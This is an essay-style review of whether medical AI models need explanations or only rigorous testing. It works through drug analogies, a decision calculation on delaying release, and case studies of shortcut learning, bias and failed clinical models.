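Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument of this kind in 2019. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. As *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) spells out, if doctors may prescribe a drug without being able to explain why it works, or why it harms some patients and not others, it seems they may also rely on a generally reliable model.

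London thinks it is reasonable to expect explanations from a structural engineer, who knows most of what keeps a bridge standing. Medical knowledge of causes is much patchier, so there is often better evidence that a treatment works than for any theory of why it works. Doctors who trusted such theories have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped it early because those taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths.

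He also doubts that doctors meet the standard that critics set for models. A doctor who adjusts a treatment because the patient is old and has two other diseases often goes beyond the published evidence. She may be unable to say exactly what she based the decision on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the same point in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. He writes a "2" and asks what makes it a two. Whatever features people name, he can draw a two that has none of them. He says radiologists recognise things on a scan in the same way.

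London interprets the pneumonia case differently from Caruana. Existing care shaped every patient's outcome, so correcting the asthma term removes one distortion and leaves any others in place. London would use the model only to predict deaths under existing care, and test it separately before using it for anything else. He adds that a readable model can encourage misuse, because people are tempted to treat its plausible risk factors as causes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks editing the model solved the problem. But the researchers found the problem by reading a rule, and London doesn't explain how they would have found it otherwise.

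London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", but he doesn't want hospitals to take accuracy on trust. He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks it has been tested on. He says developers should look for the conditions in which a model fails, test it on data from varied places, and compare it with current care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should keep checking it after release. Much of this amounts to documentation, so London still asks for a good deal of transparency about how a model was tested and how it performs, though he rejects the demand that its inner workings be transparent.

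McCoy and colleagues, who defend relying on black-box models, compare explanations of models with reasoning from biological mechanisms. Evidence-based medicine generally gives such reasoning less weight than trials that compare treated and untreated patients. McCoy and colleagues conclude that explanations matter only as a means to ends such as performance and trust. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls the logic behind this position a consistency argument because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

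### Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

Anyone who accepts the use of lithium, whose mechanism is not fully understood, has already rejected the claim that doctors may never act on a result unless they understand what produced it. Much prescribing works the same way. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug and trust it because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and other experts scrutinise it. *To explain or not to explain* sets out a similar view, that clinicians would rather have information from a trustworthy source than a full account of how that source reached it.

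A hospital cannot cite the approval of drugs to defend a model that hasn't been tested like a drug. New drugs normally go through controlled trials in patients before approval. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial.

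Test results also carry over from one hospital to another less reliably for models than for drugs. A lithium tablet has the same chemistry everywhere, even if patients respond to it differently, but a model's accuracy depends on how a hospital records its data and which scanners it owns. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, did much worse in Michigan than its fact sheet had suggested. Because of these differences, and because a maker may retrain its model next year, someone has to keep repeating the tests.

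A drug trial tests one treatment at a few doses, while a model can give a different output for every combination of inputs. A trial with thousands of patients can establish that a model improves outcomes on average, but it may include only one or two pregnant women with both asthma and pneumonia. Drug trials leave out unusual patients too, but doctors usually know something about the drug that helps them treat those patients, and an opaque model gives them nothing similar to reason from. For example, doctors don't know how lithium steadies mood, but they know it leaves the body through the kidneys, so they are careful with it in kidney disease.

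A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works may be excused because scientists do not fully understand it either. Some suppliers of models, however, understand their formula and keep it secret, which is a weaker excuse for not explaining it. People also build models and could build them differently, whereas nobody designed aspirin's effect on the body.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* also objects that medicine involves relations between people as well as cures. Patients want to make their own choices or share them with their doctor, so they need reasons they can weigh against their own values. A process that nobody can follow arguably doesn't supply any. A doctor who recommends lithium can say that the patient has bipolar disorder and that people with this illness have done better on the drug. If she relies on an opaque score, she may be unable to say which facts about the patient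 mattered.

The objection is stronger for some outputs than for others. If a program flags a mammogram, the woman mostly needs to know whether she has cancer, and further tests can settle that. If a model recommends major surgery, the patient has to choose between outcomes that she may value differently from other people.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about scarce treatments. They imagine a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one. They would use an interpretable model in this case, even if it were less accurate, because a fair procedure requires clear rules that people can know in advance.

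### The opaque surgeon

Hinton made the case for accuracy with a hypothetical cancer patient who must choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon that has a 90% cure rate but cannot explain how it works. He asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. If the figures are right, a ban would mean ten fewer cures for every hundred patients.

In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) argues that whether an AI surgeon with a higher success rate is better than a human one depends on where the rates come from, since the hardest cases may go to the human. Suppose each surgeon treats 100 patients. The AI cures 76 of 80 easy cases and 14 of 20 hard ones, for a total of 90. The human cures all 20 easy cases and 60 of 80 hard ones, for a total of 80. The human has the worse overall rate despite doing better on both easy cases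 (100% against 95%) and hard cases (75% against 70%). Mayo also notes that a human who meets an anomalous case can throw out the usual formula, and that people now do well by combining human and machine.

If one surgeon gets easier cases, the hospital needs a fairer test, which has little to do with explanations. It could trust the comparison if it assigned patients to the two surgeons at random. Rudin, who calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data, would question whether the more accurate surgeon has to be opaque.

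The question also assumes that the AI surgeon's cure rate is known, when a model's performance is what hospitals most need to find out. If a patient knew that the AI surgeon cured 90% of people with her condition, an explanation would add little to her chances. A hospital considering a new model usually has only an estimate of its performance, often based on other hospitals' patients, and has to decide how much to trust it.

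### How a requirement could delay or weaken a tool

Babic and colleagues mainly criticize post hoc explanations and object less to interpretable models. They warn that a post hoc explanation may give a doctor "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. Explanations can also confuse an investigation into a mistake, especially when a system chains together several black boxes, each with its own approximate explanation. They therefore expect few benefits from a legal requirement to provide explanations.

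Such a requirement could also delay a tool or make it less useful, in at least five ways:

- Models could become less accurate. If regulators accept only models that a simple explanation can approximate well, developers will have to avoid some complex ones. Babic and colleagues expect this to matter little for structured patient records, but much more for images and genetic sequences.
- Development could take longer. Interpretable models take more expert time to build, as Rudin accepts, and developers who kept a black box would still have to build an explanation system and test it.
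- Review could take longer. A regulator would have to assess the explanations as well as the model, and Cinà and colleagues admit that there is no agreed measure of a good one. Each update to the model could mean assessing the explanations again.
- Clinicians could spend more time on each patient. If an explanation took 30 seconds to read, a screening service that examined 50,000 women a year would need about 417 extra hours of radiologists' time.
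- Patients could come to harm in emergencies. Raghupathi (2026), in *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, warns that during a cardiac arrest, a comprehensive explanation would delay treatment that could save the patient's life.

The size of these drawbacks depends on what the rule requires. A rule could require the software to store an explanation without requiring anyone to read it at the time, which would not delay a team treating a cardiac arrest. Raghupathi himself wants comprehensive explanations for cancer treatment and complex diagnoses, and briefer ones for tools such as sepsis warnings.

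Requiring explanations reduces accuracy only if the rule limits which models developers may use. A rule that accepted any post hoc explanation would let developers keep the most accurate black box, but it would also allow explanations that misdescribe the model. The more strictly regulators require explanations to be faithful to the model, the more accuracy they may have to give up.

The testing that these critics prefer also takes time. David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto, wrote a companion article to one by Hinton on AI in medicine. He told the university that the belief in "randomized trials for everything" could slow adoption. Naylor sees most of these tools as diagnostic tests or predictors, which need validation and careful assessment but not the kind of trial that drugs go through. Babic and colleagues want more clinical trials, at least for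 some higher-risk devices. Requiring a large trial could easily delay a tool longer than requiring an explanation.

Babic and colleagues also suggest letting people test the model with different inputs. A doctor could check what the risk score would be if the patient were ten years younger or had normal blood pressure. The model itself computes these scores, so they cannot misstate its output for those inputs, but the doctor still has to work out why the score changed. Babic and colleagues say there is growing evidence that people who can interact with an algorithm become more willing to accept its predictions. This greater reliance benefits patients only when the predictions are right.

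### Where a model looked and what it found there

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current explainability methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. They argue that the methods can still help developers and auditors examine a model's behaviour across many patients.

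The best-known argument for relying on tested performance concerns heat maps. Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia and the heat map marks the lower part of one lung. That region contains a cloudy patch, which is a sign of pneumonia. It also contains part of the outline of the heart and a fine texture that varies from one X-ray machine to another. The model could have used any of these, and the map could look the same in each case because it shows only the location. A radiologist knows that cloudiness matters and is likely to assume that the model used it too.

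A heat map can therefore reveal a fault in a model more easily than it can show that the model works. When the brain-tumour model's map highlighted the patient's eyeball, something was clearly wrong, because nothing in an eyeball indicates a brain tumour. A map that highlights the tumour is reassuring but proves little.

This helps explain why the same map can be useful to an auditor and not to a doctor. An auditor only needs a reason to suspect the model. If the maps for hundreds of X-rays keep marking the same corner, the auditor can cover that corner, run the model again and see whether its outputs change. A doctor needs to know whether the diagnosis is wrong, and even a suspicious map doesn't show that. In the eyeball case, the diagnosis was right.

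Ghassemi and colleagues also object that explanations come with no guarantee of quality. In a passage that Mayo quotes, they write that "the performance of explanations is rarely tested at all". A doctor who sees a diagnosis and an explanation may therefore have an error rate only for the diagnosis, though either could be wrong.

They would put the effort into validating models across as many different populations as possible. Developers should show that their models improve patients' outcomes and that none disproportionately harms marginalised groups. For comparison, they cite acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists still disagree about how it works, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. It is a better example than aspirin in its first century because trials, not just long experience, justify its use.

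The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a September 2020 talk in which Ghassemi made a related argument about human behaviour. In her research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their decisions as much as it influenced those of non-experts. Telling doctors to be sceptical may therefore not be enough to protect them from bad advice. She also cited an experiment in which people predicting apartment prices were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula, though this is only indirect evidence about doctors.

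In the same talk, she said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population. They could learn this from a model card. She also called for aggressive bias audits that use explanations.

Ghassemi has since joined a broader attack on post hoc explanation, a 49-author position paper titled *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The 2021 article criticised current approaches, but *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* calls the whole project of explaining deep networks to win users' trust paradoxical, and warns that trying to reform it may add to the confusion. It proposes that experts test models' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well the models perform. It doesn't reject interpretable models, and it accepts that explanation tools are useful for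 debugging.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't match the model perfectly. The supposed paradox resembles Rudin's objection that no explanation of a black box can do so. An underground map distorts distances, but passengers can still use it to reach the right station because its makers know what passengers need from it. Nobody has established which distortions in an explanation are harmless when a doctor uses it, though experiments could in principle settle that. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review of 34 explanation systems in which interactive ones contributed most to users' understanding, though developers seldom built them. That finding somewhat supports Babic's suggestion that doctors should be able to question a model.

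*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) examines the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations. In *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt (2026) argues that regulators should prioritize rigorous validation, then interpretable models, and reserve post hoc explanations for auditing whole models. He would let hospitals have both an interpretable model and a black box when the black box is more accurate.

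### What a year's delay would be worth

Whether to delay a tool while developers study its explanations depends on how likely the tool is to have a hidden defect and how likely the study is to find that defect.

A sound tool saves 100 lives a year. With probability *p*, the tool has a hidden defect and instead causes 400 deaths in its first year of use, after which the developers discover the defect from the deaths and fix it. The hospitals can release the tool now or wait a year while the developers study explanations of its outputs. If the tool has a defect, the developers find it during the study with probability *d* and fix it before release.

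If the hospitals release the tool now, a sound tool saves 200 lives over two years. A defective one costs 400 lives in the first year and saves 100 in the second, a net loss of 300. The expected number of lives saved is

$$200(1-p) - 300p = 200 - 500p$$

If they wait, nobody benefits in the first year. In the second, the tool saves 100 lives if it was sound or if the study found the defect, and costs 400 if the study missed it:

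$$100(1-p) + 100pd - 400p(1-d) = 100 - 500p + 500pd$$

Waiting is better when the second total is larger than the first, which means that 500*pd* must be greater than 100, or

$$pd > \tfrac{1}{5}$$

Waiting always means losing the 100 lives that a sound tool would have saved in a year. It helps only if the tool has a defect and the study finds it. In that case, the first year of use saves 100 lives instead of causing 400 deaths, a difference of 500 lives.

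| Chance of a defect (*p*) | Chance of finding it (*d*) | *pd* | Lives saved, release now | Lives saved, wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0 | −40 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 150 | 100 |

Whether to wait for a study of the tool's explanations depends on how likely the tool is to have a defect and how likely the study is to find it. Two people who both put the chance of a defect at 40% can still disagree about waiting if only one trusts explanations to reveal it. If the chance of a defect is below one in five, even a study that finds every defect is not worth a year's wait. If the study finds fewer than one defect in five, it is not worth waiting for even if the tool is certain to have one. But a tool that is certain to have a defect is better abandoned than released, because immediate release causes more deaths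 than it prevents, on average, once the chance of a defect exceeds 40%.

The threshold of one fifth depends on the invented figures. If the study took three months instead of a year, 25 people would die because of the wait and the threshold would fall to one twentieth. The threshold also falls if defects stay hidden for longer. Three years passed between the release of Epic's first sepsis model and the publication of the Michigan test. If a defect caused harm for three years before anyone noticed, finding it in advance would save 1,500 lives instead of 500, and a year's wait would save lives on balance whenever *pd* exceeded one fifteenth.

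The example also assumes that the study never mistakes a sound feature for a defect, that developers can fix any defect without further delay, and that the hospitals must release the tool everywhere or nowhere. False alarms and slow repairs would make waiting less attractive. A trial in a few hospitals could limit the deaths from a defect while letting some patients benefit sooner.

In the example, developers do the study before release. Ghassemi and colleagues support this use of explanations, and Babic and colleagues accept it for research, so their doubts about explanations at the bedside are not a reason to think that *d* is low. The developers could, however, spend the same year on external validation, and the better choice depends on the defect. Further testing could easily have missed the asthma pattern, whereas testing alone exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model.

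## Defects found with explanations and defects found without them

Supporters of explainability often point to models that had serious faults. Abgrall and colleagues, for example, cite a group of COVID-19 X-ray models and the intensive-care model that relied on a priest's visit. But even when a paper includes heat maps, the researchers may not have found the fault through them. In several well-known cases, researchers first noticed that a model did badly on new patients, then used explanations to work out why.

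### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups had taken their training X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and those of patients without it from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, would therefore predict the disease perfectly.

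The groups had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the trained models. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how DeGrave and Janizek built a representative model and varied it to produce hundreds of models to audit. They used two datasets. The first was assembled in the usual way, with 112,120 X-rays from an American research hospital taken as negative and 408 positive X-rays that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites. The second was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, in a different period.

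DeGrave and colleagues report that the models were almost perfect on held-out images from their own dataset but much worse on the other dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on one dataset, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so a difference in how the two datasets defined the disease could not explain the gap.

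The researchers then used explanations to look for the cause. Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19: the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that label the left and right sides of the body.

As a second method, the researchers trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back again. Training penalised the networks if an image converted in both directions didn't match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the borders of the image. When the researchers ran the diagnostic models on the altered images, the diagnoses usually changed. The researchers needed this test because the networks had learned what distinguished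 the two sets of images, and the diagnostic models might have relied on different features.

The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. The researchers swapped the side markers between an X-ray from a COVID-19-positive patient and one from a negative patient. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative patient. It fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% for the positive patient, so the marker was not the only thing the model used. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four changed the output as much.

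Testing at outside hospitals was enough to show that these models were unfit for use, but explanations identified the shortcuts and gave the researchers something specific to test. The explanations also showed why outside testing could overrate the models. A model can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, the model can use it as a shortcut without losing accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure how much of the performance that remained at outside hospitals came from signs of disease rather than shortcuts.

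Some of the original developers had also produced heat maps. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that such groups published only one to three per paper, and thinks so few were unlikely to reveal an error. Documentation might have helped more, because anyone who read that the positive and negative images came from different places had good reason to distrust the accuracy figures, even without a heat map.

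Later researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses programs that each respond to one technical property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a program can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic model could use the same property to do so. The programs found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. They can detect only the properties they were built to detect, so they could miss a side marker. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes another tool for use before training, which checks large collections of X-rays and flags some for a person to review.

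### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH and Indiana images. A network trained on both hospitals' images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

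The network's AUROC was 0.931 for the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. The combined figure was higher because the AUROC is based on pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in many pairs the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A network could rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

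To check whether the networks were using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, the researchers built training sets that differed only in their pneumonia rates. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

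Heat maps had a small part in finding this defect. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They made heat maps for this network, not for the one that diagnosed pneumonia. The maps marked a metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left or right. The maps also showed that covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

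The researchers found another clue only when they looked through the images themselves. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and their pneumonia rates differed (41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department). A model trained and tested only at Mount Sinai could therefore have had the same kind of fault, with no test at another hospital to reveal it.

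### The priest's visit

Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) presented the intensive-care model in *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*. They wanted to predict deaths without choosing which facts about a patient to use, so they gave the model nearly everything staff had recorded during the first 48 hours of more than 21,000 stays. The model gave each type of entry a weight and combined the entries hour by hour. It reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 and 0.72 for two standard severity scores.

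Because the weights were part of the model, Deasy and colleagues could rank the entries by importance. A priest's visit, instructions about resuscitation and a record that a relative had taken over consent all strongly predicted death. The researchers reported this as a limitation. No fall in accuracy had alerted them, and testing the model at another hospital would probably not have revealed the problem either, since staff in most hospitals make similar entries when they expect a patient to die.

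As with the asthma rule, people found the fault by reading part of the model itself, so the case is better evidence for readable models than for post hoc explanations. The ranking wasn't always informative, though. In one hour of one patient's stay, the model prioritized an entry stating that the patient had no known drug allergies, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Deasy and colleagues suggest that a clinician could ignore such entries and look at the next most important ones. That would help the reader of the list, but the risk score would still use the entry about the priest. To find out how much of the 0.85 depended on staff's expectations, someone would have to retrain the model without those entries. As with asthma, the entries may be harmless for some purposes, such as forecasting how many beds a hospital will need.

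### Auditing skin-lesion classifiers with altered images

Heat maps are a poor way to study models that diagnose skin cancer, because the features a dermatologist looks at, such as a mole's colour and pattern, occupy the same part of the image. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). A counterfactual image is a copy of a photograph, altered to show what changes would make the model give a different answer.

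The researchers audited five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps already available to consumers, two came from published research, and they built the fifth to imitate the winner of a melanoma competition. They wanted to include other prominent models, but the developers declined to share them in full.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator, a network that produces images. From a photograph of a lesion, the generator made one copy that the classifier would classify as benign and another that it would classify as malignant. Both copies had to look realistic and stay close to the original. An earlier version of the method sometimes changed details that had no effect on the classifier, so the researchers altered the training to discourage this. They compared the two copies with each other, not with the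 original, so that flaws the generator introduced into every image would be less likely to mislead them.

The researchers discarded pairs in which the classifier didn't give a copy the intended answer, or in which dermatologists saw obvious artefacts. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of pairs separately, in random order and without knowing which copy was which. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed every difference. The researchers worked out which features moved each classifier towards either answer by counting how often a feature differed and in which copy it was stronger.

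Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually pushed the answer towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was a classifier that had not been trained on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Darker pigment in those images did not push it towards melanoma in the usual way. The classifiers also responded to the texture of the skin around the lesion and to the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance can depend on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that uses it could change its answer when the photograph is taken with a different phone. The surrounding skin is less clearly a shortcut, because sun damage there is a risk factor for skin cancer.

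The researchers again found the problem first through testing. Before making any altered images, they ran all five classifiers on a dataset that none of the developers had used for training, and no classifier performed satisfactorily. The audit identified plausible causes but didn't establish that any of them was responsible for the poor results. The dataset's more varied skin tones and rarer diseases may also have contributed.

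The counts also need careful interpretation. A feature can appear often because the classifier depends on it heavily, because it is relevant to many of the photographs, or because it is easy for the generator to change. Dermatologists may also overlook a subtle change that has a large effect on the classifier. Generators have improved since then. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell altered retinal images from real ones. More realistic images are easier for doctors to read, but they don't by themselves show which of several changes affected the classifier's output.

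### Faults that testing found

The best-known case of bias in a clinical model was found without an explanation method. Many American health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores of Black and White patients at a large hospital with how ill the patients were. They found that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

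The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race as an input, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the fault, at that hospital or any other. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a measure the model had not been trained to predict. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of automatically referred patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

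An explanation would probably not have helped much. A list of influential features might have shown past spending and past diagnoses at the top, both sensible predictors of cost. Documentation had a better chance of exposing the problem, because the developer knew that the model predicted future cost, and a hospital that read this on a model card could have asked whether cost was what it wanted to know. The hospital would still have needed the comparison by race to learn who was losing out and by how much.

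The Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model found defects using the model's scores and patients' records, without needing Epic's proprietary formula. Besides the low AUROC, Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis at the alert threshold they examined, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalised patients. An outside hospital can nearly always test a proprietary model, even though it often cannot explain the model in any depth.

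Testing can also reveal that a model is repeating what staff already know, as the model that used the priest's visit did. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), by another Michigan group, re-examined the Epic model using only the scores it gave before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Those scores did about as well as guessing. To find this, the group had to think of the possibility and have records with accurate times, but they did not need to know which inputs reflected the doctors' suspicion.

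DeGrave mentions two more faults that researchers found this way. Some models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Researchers discovered this through subgroup testing, which measures accuracy separately for different kinds of patient, in this case those with and without a drain. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. Testing at another hospital might not expose the fault, because doctors everywhere use drains.

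The other model, a skin-cancer classifier approved for sale in Europe, was influenced by the violet ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. The researchers photographed lesions before and after they were marked and compared the classifier's outputs. The test works like swapping the side markers on an X-ray, except that the researchers guessed what to change without a heat map to suggest it.

### Recorded race in medical images

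*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks can infer a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. On chest X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body mass index alone gave 0.55 and breast density 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The networks could still infer race from images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

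Heat maps did not identify a part of the body that indicated race, and covering parts of the image did not stop the networks from identifying it. DeGrave suggests that networks may use features that people find hard to recognise. If so, heat maps can reveal little, and altered images would help only if a person could see what had changed.

A diagnostic model could contain information about race without using it to diagnose anything, so the ability to infer race is not itself a defect. But if the training data link race to a diagnosis for bad reasons, for example because doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in Black patients, the model could learn that link even when nobody gives it the patient's race. A hospital can check for this harm by comparing the model's error rates across racial groups, provided it has recorded race and the diagnoses used to identify errors are not biased in the same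 way.

### Language models

A language model accepts any text, so auditors can change one detail of a case and see whether the advice changes. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models this way on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical facts. One version had no personal description, and the others identified the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or wealthy. Models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and recommended mental-health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate.

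In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed details that should matter even less, such as typing errors, extra spaces and how hesitantly a patient wrote. The changes made models more likely to recommend that patients care for themselves at home. A patient who is anxious or writes poor English could therefore get worse advice for the same symptoms.

Neither study required an explanation of how the models worked. However, someone has to decide which details to change, and people are more likely to test race or income than spacing. The method can show that a detail affects the answer, but not what the model associates with that detail.

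In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to find such associations inside Gemma 2, a family of fairly small Google models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Thousands of numbers inside such a model change as it processes text, and few of them mean anything alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts those numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers try to work out what each feature represents from the text that activates it.

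One feature became active on phrases such as "African American", but also on words such as "incarceration". When the researchers strengthened it, the model rated a patient as more likely to become belligerent, a link that an auditor might not have thought to test. But the researchers were already looking for racial bias, so the method didn't reveal a problem they hadn't suspected. Weakening the feature reduced bias in simple tests but was less successful in realistic clinical tasks. The model may represent race in other ways that this feature doesn't capture.

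### Which checks find which faults

External validation catches shortcuts that differ between hospitals, such as side markers and pneumonia rates, because a model that depends on them does worse elsewhere. It misses shortcuts that are the same everywhere, such as chest drains, and models that accurately predict the wrong thing, such as the cost score. Subgroup testing can catch both, but only if someone chooses the right groups and the records identify them. For example, developers wouldn't test the model separately on patients visited by a priest unless they already suspected that the visits mattered.

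Explanations are most useful in that last situation, because they can point to a shortcut that nobody had thought to check for. Trying them also takes less work than collecting records from another hospital. But somebody still has to recognise that the model shouldn't rely on the highlighted feature, which is easier when the feature is a priest than when it is a pattern of background skin. A separate test, such as swapping the markers, is then needed to confirm that the model does rely on it.

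| Model | Fault | First sign of trouble | What identified the fault | Would external validation have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | Used side markers and patient position | Separate sources for positive and negative images, then lower accuracy elsewhere | Heat maps, altered images and swapped markers | In part |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Recognised the hospital | Lower accuracy elsewhere | Tests within each hospital and with different pneumonia rates | Yes |
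| Deaths in intensive care | Used signs that staff expected a death | The model's own ranking of entries | The same ranking | Probably not |
| Skin lesions | Used colour balance and perhaps background skin | Poor results on outside images | Altered images that dermatologists compared | The poor results, but not the cause |
| Care-management score | Treated cost as need | Comparison of Black and White patients | The same comparison | No |
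| Epic sepsis, version 1 | Missed most cases | External validation | External validation | Yes |
| Collapsed lung | Used chest drains | Drains visible in many positive images | Subgroup testing | Probably not |
| Skin-cancer classifier | Responded to surgical ink | Suspicion about the ink | Photographs before and after marking | Only if marking habits differed |
| Medical language models | Advice varied with income, identity and typing errors | Existing concern about bias | Changing one detail at a time | No |

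In these cases, a post hoc explanation was never the first sign of a problem in a model that had otherwise passed its tests. The closest example in the literature on explanations is the brain-tumour model whose heat map marked the patient's eyeball. People did find two faults, the priest's visit and the asthma rule, in models that looked accurate, but they found them by reading the models' own rules or weights.

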